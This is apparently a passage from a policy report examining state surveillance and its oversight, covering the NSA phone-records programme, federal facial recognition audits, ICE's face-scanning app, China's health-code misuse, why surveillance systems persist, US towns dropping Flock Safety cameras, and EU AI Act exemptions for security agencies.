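In the Tufts Now interview *Shadow Government* (2014), Glennon described the network as having "no leader and no formal structure", and he does not allege a conspiracy. The network's members respond to ordinary incentives. For instance, an official who exaggerates a threat risks much less than one who overlooks a real one.

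His evidence is how little changed when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush. Obama kept the military prison at Guantánamo Bay open. The FBI went on opening "assessments", inquiries that need no factual basis, and logged 82,325 of them between 2009 and 2011. The NSA kept collecting Americans' phone records. A former CIA lawyer said the new administration changed "virtually nothing" in the CIA's programmes apart from harsh interrogation.

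Continuity alone can't prove the thesis, because policy would look just as constant if presidents chose it themselves for fear of blame. A better test is whether agencies got their way when a president wanted something else, and the examples on Glennon's list are mixed. Obama ended torture, and the CIA complied. He authorised about six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush, a large change of policy. Guantánamo stayed open mainly because Congress forbade spending money on moving its prisoners to the United States. Glennon describes judicial review as negligible, but in 2012 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the administration's claim that police could attach GPS trackers to some people's cars without a warrant.

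The strongest item on the list is officials' claim to The Washington Post in 2013 that Obama had learned only that summer that the NSA was spying on the leaders of allied countries. The officials had a motive to say so, since those allies were furious. If the claim was true, the NSA had been taking diplomatic risks that most presidents would want to weigh for themselves.

*Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, published by the University of Virginia's law school, calls the theory "only partly correct". The reviewer points out that Congress gave the agencies some of their powers by statute, and that the White House led recent policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. The objection is fair, but it mostly concerns large public decisions. A president can direct policy towards Cuba without knowing which databases the NSA's analysts search.

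### Zegart on Congress

In *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, published in New Rambler Review, the political scientist Clifford Bob summarises Glennon as saying that the constitutional institutions have "ceded power". If they gave it up, they might be able to take it back. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explains why Congress has not tried very hard. Zegart accepts that officials withheld information under Bush, but she thinks Congress's worst problems are of its own making.

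Zegart compared how much work congressional committees did. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, public and secret, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations and 241 for Commerce. These counts are crude because much oversight happens in phone calls, and an agency may drop a plan because it fears a hearing, which outsiders wouldn't see. But nearly all of the more than 80 officials, legislators and staff she interviewed also thought that oversight was bad and getting worse.

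Legislators lack expertise in intelligence, partly because voters do not reward it. A senator from Iowa has to understand farming to keep the job, but no state has a large bloc of voters who care how intelligence agencies are managed. Only two of the 535 members of Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, by contrast, typically a third or more of members had military experience.

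Congress also made it harder for its members to learn about intelligence by limiting their time on the intelligence committees. The House set a limit of four terms, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight years. Defenders of the limits say they stop members from getting too close to the agencies, but Congress has never applied that reasoning to the armed services committees. Zegart thinks the limits survive because members want to move to committees that can do more for their districts.

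In her account, legislators keep themselves ignorant for electoral reasons and could fix much of the problem by changing their own rules. But longer service does not guarantee tougher oversight, because a member who has spent 20 years with the same officials may understand them better and question them less.

### The phone-records programme

The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records allows a closer test, because officials declassified many documents about it. Certain US telephone companies gave the agency nearly all their call records every day. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

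| Period | Authority for the programme | Who knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2001 to May 2006 | Presidential orders, renewed every 30 to 45 days | The White House, some officials, a few congressional leaders and judges |
| May 2006 to June 2013 | Orders of the secret surveillance court under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, renewed about every 90 days | Also the intelligence committees, and other members who had read a classified paper |
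| June 2013 to June 2015 | The same kind of court order | The public, after Edward Snowden's leak |
| June to November 2015 | A transition period in a new law, the USA FREEDOM Act | The public |

President Bush started the programme, judges approved it from 2006, and Obama kept it. The NSA had authority from somebody above it in each of these periods.

The NSA's legal authority to collect phone records in bulk was weaker than it looked. Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain business records that were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government argued that everybody's phone records were relevant because investigators might one day need to search them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected that argument in 2014. Its chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the government's reading removed any limit from the word "relevant" (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014).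 The board also pointed out that the statute let the FBI collect records and did not mention the NSA.

The government had secretly reinterpreted a public law. The surveillance court approved the programme for seven years before a judge wrote an opinion, in August 2013, explaining why Section 215 allowed it. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011. Before those votes, members could read a classified paper about the programme only in a secure room, for a limited time and without their staff. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with the rest of the House at all. When the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the programme, the government argued that Congress had approved it by renewing the section. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress could not have approved something that many of its members did not know about.

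### What the overseers caught

The surveillance court had tried to protect privacy by restricting searches. An analyst could look up a phone number only after one of 22 designated officials had found a reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and the contacts of that second group. If, for illustration, each phone had been in contact with 100 others, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

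The NSA did not follow the rule. Every day it compared the incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) records that in January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had passed the suspicion test. The agency had been making these comparisons since the court first approved the programme, and had repeatedly told the judges that the numbers on the list met the standard.

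The NSA's explanation was partly that some staff thought the rule covered only "archived" records. The judge, Reggie Walton, wrote that this reading "strains credulity", since the NSA itself decided when to archive a record. But the papers show more confusion than deceit. An NSA lawyer had circulated the first inaccurate description and asked colleagues to make sure it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. The NSA admitted that no single person fully understood the system. In another incident, 31 analysts searched the records without realising it.

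Walton wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the programme, and that it no longer trusted the government to do so. He was unimpressed by three preliminary FBI investigations in nearly three years as evidence of the programme's value, and asked for proof. Yet he let it continue, Courthouse News reported, because the government repeatedly said it was vital to national security. Walton also ordered the NSA to seek the court's approval for its searches, according to the intelligence director's list of declassified documents, which the privacy news site PogoWasRight reposted.

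The episode supports both sides of the argument about oversight. The government reported the breaches itself, and the court acted within weeks. But the breaches had lasted more than two years, and the judges relied on facts from the agency they were judging.

Nobody with the power to end the programme did so until the public knew about it. The oversight board, which had full access to secret evidence, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect only once in seven years, and that suspect was not planning an attack. Medine stressed that the board had found no bad faith. The board recommended ending the programme, although two of its five members disagreed.

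The board's history shows how late anyone asked whether the programme fitted the government's stated commitment to privacy. The 9/11 Commission proposed such a watchdog in 2004, and Congress gave the board its present form in 2007. It did not have all its members until May 2013, when Medine took office five days before the first leaked stories appeared. Obama asked it only after the leaks to examine where "our counterterrorism efforts and our values come into tension".

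Politicians acted fairly quickly once the public knew about bulk collection under Section 215. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, and the collection stopped that November. *CA2 Denies Injunctive Relief in ACLU v. Clapper* (Jurecic, 2015) reports that the appeals court refused in October to halt it sooner, because the new law authorised it during the transition. Congress's action is hard to reconcile with Glennon's view that the elected institutions only appear to be in charge, though it took an illegal leak to make them act.

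### Facial recognition without training or policy

Staff at US agencies started using facial recognition on their own, and their managers found out later, if at all. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), 14 of them used the technology in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems owned by outside organizations such as state police or private companies. Only one of the 14 knew which outside systems its employees were using. Six agencies searched images of the protests and riots that followed a police officer's killing of George Floyd in 2020, and said they had searched only for people suspected of crimes.

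A second audit, GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), looked at seven agencies in the departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The six that had records ran about 60,000 searches in total before they required any training. Four of the seven had no policy on facial recognition and civil liberties. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 employees with access to one service had completed the training. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI ethics council and privacy unit that certain staff had to take it, when the FBI only recommended it. In this clear case of decoupling, the bureau's internal watchdogs were in much the same position as the surveillance court, checking compliance with a rule that was not applied in practice.

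These audits also led to changes. Agencies have now completed seven of the ten recommendations in the 2023 audit. The FBI made training compulsory, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) let its two services lapse, and the Fish and Wildlife Service stopped using outside facial recognition. Congress had asked for no new law, and the agencies accepted nearly everything the auditors proposed, which suggests that much of the earlier conduct was careless.

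Political leaders are responsible for two remaining gaps. The Justice Department issued an interim policy in December 2023 and later put the final version on hold. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives then stopped work on their own policies, and by March 2026 neither had assessed the risks of the outside systems its staff used.

Police in San Francisco and Austin have also got round bans on facial recognition by asking neighbouring forces to run photographs for them. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019, and Austin did the same in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match, and that Austin's had received results from at least 13 searches. A San Francisco police spokesman said the requests broke the city's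 ordinance and that the department had not authorised them.

In both cities the elected council had written the principle into law, but individual officers evaded it. The number of searches they outsourced is small for forces that investigate thousands of crimes a year. The bans probably prevented many more searches than that, unless officers outsourced others that left no record.

### Immigration enforcement's phone app

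Immigration enforcement since 2025 looks different, because the agencies were doing what the president wanted. ICE and CBP agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search government databases for a match. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it on American protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people cannot refuse the scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

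A 2023 directive from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies, barred staff from taking enforcement action based on a face recognition match alone. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), civil-liberties groups cited the directive and complained that ICE agents could apparently treat a match as conclusive proof of a person's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicted it. They also objected that people could not opt out, though the directive gave a right to decline only outside law enforcement.

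By then the directive no longer restrained anyone. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn't Do What DHS Says* quotes a WIRED investigation, which found that DHS approved the app in May 2025 after dismantling its central privacy reviews and quietly removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. A former employee of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, oversaw the changes. WIRED also found that the app cannot verify who a person is, although the department presents it as an identification tool. Removing the limits was a formal withdrawal, one of the ways to depart from a promise listed earlier, but the department did not announce it, so it lacked the openness that is withdrawal's one advantage over the others.

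The app is one of many tools ICE has. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* lists a $30 million award in April 2025 to Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a platform called ImmigrationOS, and a plan that August to buy iris scanners. ICE then signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million with Clearview AI, which claims to hold more than 70 billion photographs, many of them copied from social media. CBP had let its outside face-search services lapse after the GAO audit, but a little over two years later, in February 2026, it signed its own Clearview contract, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

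The system is expanding to other agencies and other kinds of data. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand police agencies. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) describes ICE's mass analysis of voter data and its plans to move the results into a Palantir enforcement system. The Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime, according to 404 Media reporting quoted in *Border patrol* (Cushing, 2026).

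Elected officials are also responsible for this. Donald Trump campaigned on mass deportation, his appointees removed the limits, and in July 2025 Congress voted ICE about $75 billion. Some of it predates him. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, traces a critical part of DHS's present system to a contract from six years earlier, which ICE kept through the Biden administration. In February 2025, the DHS inspector general reported that the department had initially left 66 uses of AI, including ICE's facial recognition, out of a compulsory public inventory (Nextgov, *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, 2026).

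Legislators and the public lacked information about Mobile Fortify. By June 2026 DHS had still not published a policy for the app, though members of Congress had asked for one. The main privacy document to become public was a preliminary internal form. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes a gap between the form's admissions about the app and what ICE says about its compliance with the law.

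### China's local officials

Chinese officials work under an ideology that gives individual privacy much less weight, but some of their incentives are familiar. Beijing judges local officials partly by whether they prevent protests and petitions. Under the "one-vote veto", a serious failure to keep order can block an official's promotion regardless of other achievements. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that such targets lead officials to manipulate the figures they report. The central government therefore has its own principal–agent problem, since a county that reports no unrest may be calm or may be hiding trouble.

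The same essay explains why software does not solve this. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will catch about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. An official whose career depends on missing nobody will still want to act on the whole list, because the errors harm the people flagged rather than the official. The NSA's alert list, in which nearly nine-tenths of the numbers were untested, came from agents with a similar fear of missing something.

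In June 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province, who could not withdraw their savings, tried to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Their phones' Covid health codes turned red, which barred them from public transport and could put them in quarantine. The codes existed to control infection. A city inquiry found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority, and five officials lost their posts or received other punishments. This was function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond those approved, and local officials decided on it themselves. The depositors worked out what had happened within days and complained loudly online, so complaints from the people affected provided some check on officials even in China.

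China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, applies to government bodies as well as companies, but companies face much heavier penalties. A company that seriously violates the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. In July 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under this and two other data laws. When a government body breaks the law, a superior body tells it to correct the fault and may discipline the staff responsible. Government bodies need not notify people about the use of their data if doing so would impede their official duties. Large platforms must also file details of their recommendation algorithms with the state, but the state has no comparable duty to disclose its own to the public.

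Like China, many democracies make an exception for security by exempting intelligence agencies from their AI laws. China differs more in what it asks its officials to prevent. American agencies mostly have orders to stop attacks, so a protest database is at least an embarrassment to them, whereas Chinese officials have a formal duty to prevent protest. In China, the remedy for official overreach also has to come from above. Authorities under Beijing could punish five people for misusing the health codes, but no Chinese court could have ruled that the government had no legal authority for the system itself, as the American appeals court did on phone records.

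## Why are surveillance systems seldom withdrawn once installed?

Keeping a surveillance system usually costs less than buying it did, and more officials come to rely on it each year. A system can therefore outlast the emergency that justified it and the politicians who approved it. German states seldom abolished police checks that require no suspicion, and American agencies went on collecting foreigners' messages after Section 702 had lapsed. But governments sometimes remove systems. More than 200 American cities and counties have dropped licence-plate cameras from one company, Flock Safety, 90 of them in August 2026 alone.

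### Increasing returns and the ratchet

Path dependence means that early choices make later reversal difficult, so a system persists after its original reasons have gone. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) explained this with the economic idea of increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step the same way more attractive than the alternatives.

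Pierson uses the example of an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next is 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. The mixture eventually settles, but nobody can predict at the start where. Early draws matter most, since the hundredth changes the mixture by less than one percentage point.

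Pierson thought politics was more prone to this kind of persistence than markets are. A firm with a poor product loses customers, but a poor policy may have no competitor, and voters often can't tell whether it works. People who gain power can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour. Legislatures also deliberately make many rules hard to repeal so that others can rely on them. The theory's weakness is that a system may also last because it is still useful, and an outside observer can't tell the two cases apart from persistence alone.

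*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, describes a related pattern in the growth of the US federal government. In a war or depression, the government takes on new powers, and afterwards it gives up only some of them, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close every bank in the country. Higgs also thought that people who have lived with a power come to see it as normal.

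Higgs found an exception in the depression of the 1890s, when President Grover Cleveland's administration refused most demands for intervention. He attributed this to the widespread belief in limited government at the time. On his account, a principle can constrain a government in a crisis as long as officials and voters still hold it. However, he drew on a handful of emergencies in one country, and the federal government has also grown in calmer decades.

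### Why a bad purchase can be worth keeping

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera network costs a city $1,000,000 to install and $150,000 a year to run. It lasts five years, and its help in solving crimes is worth $250,000 a year to the city.

| Decision | Benefit over five years | Cost over five years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the network today | $1,250,000 | $1,750,000 | −$500,000 |
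| Keep a network already installed | $1,250,000 | $750,000 | +$500,000 |

The city should not buy the network, but if an earlier council has already bought it, the present council should keep it. The $1,000,000 is a sunk cost, which the city can't recover whatever it decides. If the city must also pay $200,000 to take the cameras down and end the contract, it will keep them even when their benefit falls to $120,000 a year, because running them at a loss of $30,000 a year for five years costs only $150,000.

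More generally, let S be the benefit minus the running costs over the system's remaining life, K the price of installing it and R the price of removing it. A city that counts only money should

buy if S > K, and remove if S < −R

In the example, a city with S between −$200,000 and $1,000,000 would not buy the network, but would keep it if it were already installed. This is true even if no one makes a mistake. Officials who approved the purchase may also defend it to avoid admitting that they wasted money, which makes removal even less likely.

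The calculation also leaves out privacy. If residents' lost privacy were worth more than $140,000 a year, the city should remove the network, but city budgets don't include that loss.

Several things raise S or R as a system gets older. Police officers learn to use the system and plan their work around it. Its stored data become more useful because investigators can look back at people who were not suspects at the time. Supplier contracts run for years and may carry penalties for leaving early. Other agencies also start to use the system, so switching it off disrupts work that the owner neither pays for nor supervises. Legislatures make temporary powers permanent.

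### Function creep

Officials' use of health codes against bank depositors in Henan was a case of function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defined it more narrowly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Through a series of small, barely noticed changes, the system becomes a different one without the open legislative debate and decision that a new system would have needed. Each new use also gives another group a reason to keep the system, which raises S.

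In March 2020 Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby, and it later handed out tokens that did the same. Ministers said the government would use the data only to trace infections. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined. On 4 January a junior minister told Parliament that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. The minister in charge of the project, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurances. The police had already used the power once, in a murder case.

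After public complaints, Singapore's Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that legitimised police use of TraceTogether data but limited it to seven categories of serious crime. The law also required the government to delete the data once they were no longer needed for the epidemic. In February 2023 the government announced that it was shutting down the system and deleting the data, except those from a murder case. TraceTogether had only one main purpose and was a nuisance to everyone who had to use it, so few officials had a reason to defend it.

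A French law of May 2023 allowed the authorities to run software on camera footage from large events, including the 2024 Olympics, as an experiment until 31 March 2025. The software was meant to detect things such as abandoned bags, fires and dangerous crowding, and the law ruled out facial recognition. An official evaluation found that the results varied widely. The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but poor at detecting abandoned objects. Parliament nevertheless voted in early 2025 to continue the experiment until the end of 2027. The Constitutional Council struck out that extension in April because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill, which was about public transport safety. The government then put it into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and both houses had voted for it by January 2026.

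France's emergency powers fit Higgs's ratchet more closely. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, and Parliament extended it six times. It ended on 1 November 2017 under his successor, Emmanuel Macron. Two days earlier, a new law had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law, including house searches and orders confining terrorism suspects to their home area. Searches now needed a judge's approval, which they had not needed under the state of emergency.

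The 2017 law had a sunset clause, under which these powers would expire at the end of 2020 unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament first moved the date to July 2021, then passed a law that year making the powers permanent. The 2021 law also made permanent an experiment dating from 2015, in which algorithms scan communications records for signs of terrorism. The sunset clauses made Parliament vote again, but each time it voted to keep the powers.

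### What Flock's cameras were for

Flock Safety, which Garrett Langley, Paige Todd and a colleague founded in Atlanta in 2017, makes automatic licence-plate readers. It first sold them to homeowners' associations and neighbourhood watch groups (Wilkins, 2026, *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs*). Its founders still describe their original mission as "to solve crime" (Wenk, 2026, *Flock Safety to lay off 28% of workforce*). Flock talked to towns mostly about stolen cars, burglaries and missing children, and told them that each customer owned its data and chose whom to share it with.

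Flock's cameras record each vehicle's plate and appearance, along with the place and time, and police can ask for an alert when a particular car passes. By October 2026 Flock had about 120,000 cameras in 49 states and more than 4,800 police agencies as customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

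Much of the system's value comes from the connections between towns. Agencies that joined a national search tool could search other places' cameras, but generally had to open their own in return. This is a strong case of increasing returns, because each town that joins makes the tool more useful to the others. Capitol Fax (2025) quotes reporting on searches that each covered at least 6,315 networks and 82,000 devices. Massachusetts shares drivers' locations with more than 7,000 agencies and organisations, according to RealClearWire's *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of a campaign group. A council that had approved a dozen cameras to catch burglars had in effect also joined a national tracking system, often without voting on it.

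### Immigration searches and state limits

In 2025 reporters found that local police had repeatedly looked up vehicles around the country for ICE, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. A Texas officer had also searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. Officials said the sheriff was responding to her family's request to find her.

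Some of these cameras stood in states whose laws forbid such uses. A 2023 Illinois law prohibits operators of licence-plate readers from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws, Capitol News Illinois explains. Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, who had backed the law, ordered an audit in June 2025. It found 262 immigration-related searches through the cameras of one Chicago suburb, Mount Prospect, Illinois Times reported. In Virginia, police logs showed about 50 such searches in at least five counties, despite prohibitions there.

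In August 2025 Giannoulias announced that the border agency CBP had gained access to Illinois cameras, and he ordered Flock to end that access, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. CBP had taken part in a pilot programme with Flock. MCAC's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* makes clear that Giannoulias did not say CBP's searches concerned immigration, so the evidence of a forbidden purpose is stronger for the Mount Prospect searches than for CBP's. Flock's chief legal officer called the episode a communication error.

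Flock Safety made concessions, pausing its federal pilot programmes and stopping out-of-state agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia. The company had relied on agencies' promises to follow state law. It said it had cut off 47 agencies' access to Illinois data because they made that promise and then repeatedly and openly gave forbidden reasons for their searches.

The breaches became known because officers type in a reason for each search, and journalists and auditors can obtain the system's log. The counts are minimum figures because they would not include an officer who typed only "investigation".

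### How many towns ended their contracts

Two Chicago suburbs, Evanston and Oak Park, moved to end their contracts soon after the audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. Springfield, the state capital, expected no change of policy. Most of the reaction came a year later. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union counted more than 55 localities that had ended contracts in the year to July 2026. The Los Angeles police ended theirs that month, though ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract* (2026) described this as "at least for now", pending a review.

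Cities then began dropping Flock's cameras much faster. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had done so since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Chemello (2026), in *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*, links the increase to investigations by journalists and authorities into how police used the data. *Flock Safety cuts 391 jobs* (2026), from the small Atlanta outlet Focal News, reports that more than 280 police agencies had cancelled or declined to renew their contracts by early December.

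Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as cancellations, and volunteers help maintain it. The figure of 280 is also only about 6% of Flock's police customers. Dropping Flock doesn't always mean giving up plate readers. Falmouth, Maine, is replacing its Flock cameras with ones from a competitor, Axon, under an arrangement that officials say excludes federal sharing, according to *Flock Cameras in Maine*, a page by the security company Cunningham Security.

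The cancellations still hurt the company. Flock was worth $8.4 billion in April 2026, but it shed 18% of its staff through voluntary departures in October and announced on 2 December that it would lay off another 28% (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). It also plans to add protections against abuse of its cameras.

### Why towns could remove the cameras

Nobody has yet compared the towns that left Flock with those that stayed, so it is uncertain why some left. But several of the things that usually keep a surveillance system in place were weak in this case.

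Flock owns the cameras and rents them out for around $3,000 each a year, so a town that leaves has little sunk cost. K and R in the earlier formula are both small, so there is only a narrow range in which a council would keep a system it wouldn't buy. Renting has a drawback when the supplier is slow to collect its equipment. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) describes how the author's city, Plymouth, cancelled after the cameras had wrongly flagged him. A month later Flock still wouldn't say when it would collect the cameras, and the police chief unplugged them.

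The system was also visible to the public, unlike the NSA's phone-records programme. The cameras stand on poles by the road, and the search logs record who used them and why. Connections between agencies normally make a system harder to remove, but here they became the main reason to remove it. Residents who trusted their local police might not trust thousands of other agencies, and a town could keep those agencies out simply by leaving the network.

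In League City, a Houston suburb with 55 Flock license plate cameras, residents voted against keeping them on 3 November 2026, by 25,436 to 21,673 according to unofficial results (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). The vote was advisory, but the council had unanimously promised to obey it, and the city began the removal process the next day (Spurs, 2026, *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras*). The mayor, Nick Long, had said that the cameras "definitely work" and "definitely have privacy concerns", and he mentioned a missing 15-year-old whom they had helped to find. He proposed the referendum because he saw strong feelings on both sides. It also reduced the political risk of removal, because nobody could blame a single politician for the voters' decision after an unsolved crime.

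Opposition came from both parties. Three Republican legislators started a petition for a ban in Auburn, Maine (Davis, 2026, *State legislators start petition to ban Flock cameras*). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, moved in August to stop state agencies from funding Flock cameras, although President Trump said that he liked them. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the independent Bernie Sanders introduced separate bills to restrict plate readers. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Flock promised to read plates but built a system able to track dissenters. A poll of Georgia voters that Wenk cites found 51% against police use of surveillance cameras and 43% in favour, with opposition higher among Democrats. The poll and the League City result show a much closer division than The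 Intercept's Sam Biddle describes in *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), where he says that "the entire political spectrum hates these".

State law had an effect, though a smaller one than public anger. Without the 2023 law, Giannoulias would have had no legal basis for ordering Flock to shut off CBP's access, and Flock might not have closed Illinois cameras to searches from elsewhere. But neither the law nor the audit made Illinois towns take their cameras down, and cameras in states without such laws remained open to the same searches.

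San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). In York, Maine, which had paused its cameras before the election, voters approved a measure to remove them and to require a public vote before the town installs any new surveillance technology. A future council that wants cameras will have to persuade residents first, whereas opponents of the Flock cameras had to organise a petition to remove a system already in place.

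## How do AI laws treat the state's own security agencies?

AI laws mostly exempt intelligence and defence agencies, and they limit the police less than their bans suggest. The European Union's AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, but it lets each member state make exceptions, and it doesn't apply to national-security work. A government can therefore fully comply with the Act while its security agencies carry on much as before. Hungary's government probably broke the Act in 2025, and the people affected have since gained more protection from an election than from the Act.

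### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a few uses of AI, imposes duties such as testing and record-keeping on "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other software largely unregulated. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act. The exemption also covers private contractors that run such systems for intelligence agencies.

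The EU AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses depends on what a system is used for, not on who owns it. Under Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, the Act doesn't cover police software when an agency uses it for national security, but it does cover military software when a police force uses it against ordinary crime. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from a compliance-software company, concludes that the recital keeps the exclusion narrow. This is true for manufacturers, since a company that sells one product for both policing and intelligence has to meet the Act's standards. The people under surveillance benefit less, because an intelligence agency that buys the product can still use it for national security without following the Act.

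The Act does not define national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice described it as protecting the essential functions of the state from serious destabilisation, for example by terrorists. Ordinary crime and most protests would not qualify. But *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog, points out that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is everyday police work. It also argues that the Act's national security exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law, so a future ruling could narrow it. Until somebody brings such a case, an agency that wants to use a system will usually decide for itself whether the use counts as national security, much as ICE's acting head certified his own agency's spyware.

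### The ban on live facial recognition by police

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has forbidden police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. In practice this mostly means live facial recognition, though the term also covers recognising people by their voice or walk. The Act allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for particular victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
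- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a crime from a list that includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can use one of these exceptions only after their country has passed a law adopting it. A country may adopt all, some or none, so the extent of the ban depends on national politics. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, limit the search to particular people, places and times, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, as the online guide *Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

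The ban also covers only the identification of people, so it doesn't apply to software like France's, which looks for abandoned bags and crowding. It doesn't bind Denmark either, because Denmark has opted out of EU rules on policing. Most of the Act's prohibitions rest on the EU's power over the single market, but this one rests on its power to protect personal data, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

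The ban on live identification also does not cover police who search recorded footage afterwards. The Act classes the software for these searches as high-risk, and its rules will forbid untargeted searches that have no link to a crime. Police will have to register such systems in a non-public section of an EU database. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It left the ban on live identification in place. Until the duties start, the main EU limit on searching footage is data-protection law, which lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

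### Scanning faces at a demonstration

If police expected 20,000 people at a march against a pension reform and wanted to put face-matching cameras along the route, the Act would give fairly clear answers for most versions of the plan.

| Plan | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scan everyone live to record who attended | Illegal |
| Scan live for people who owe fines or once sprayed graffiti | Illegal |
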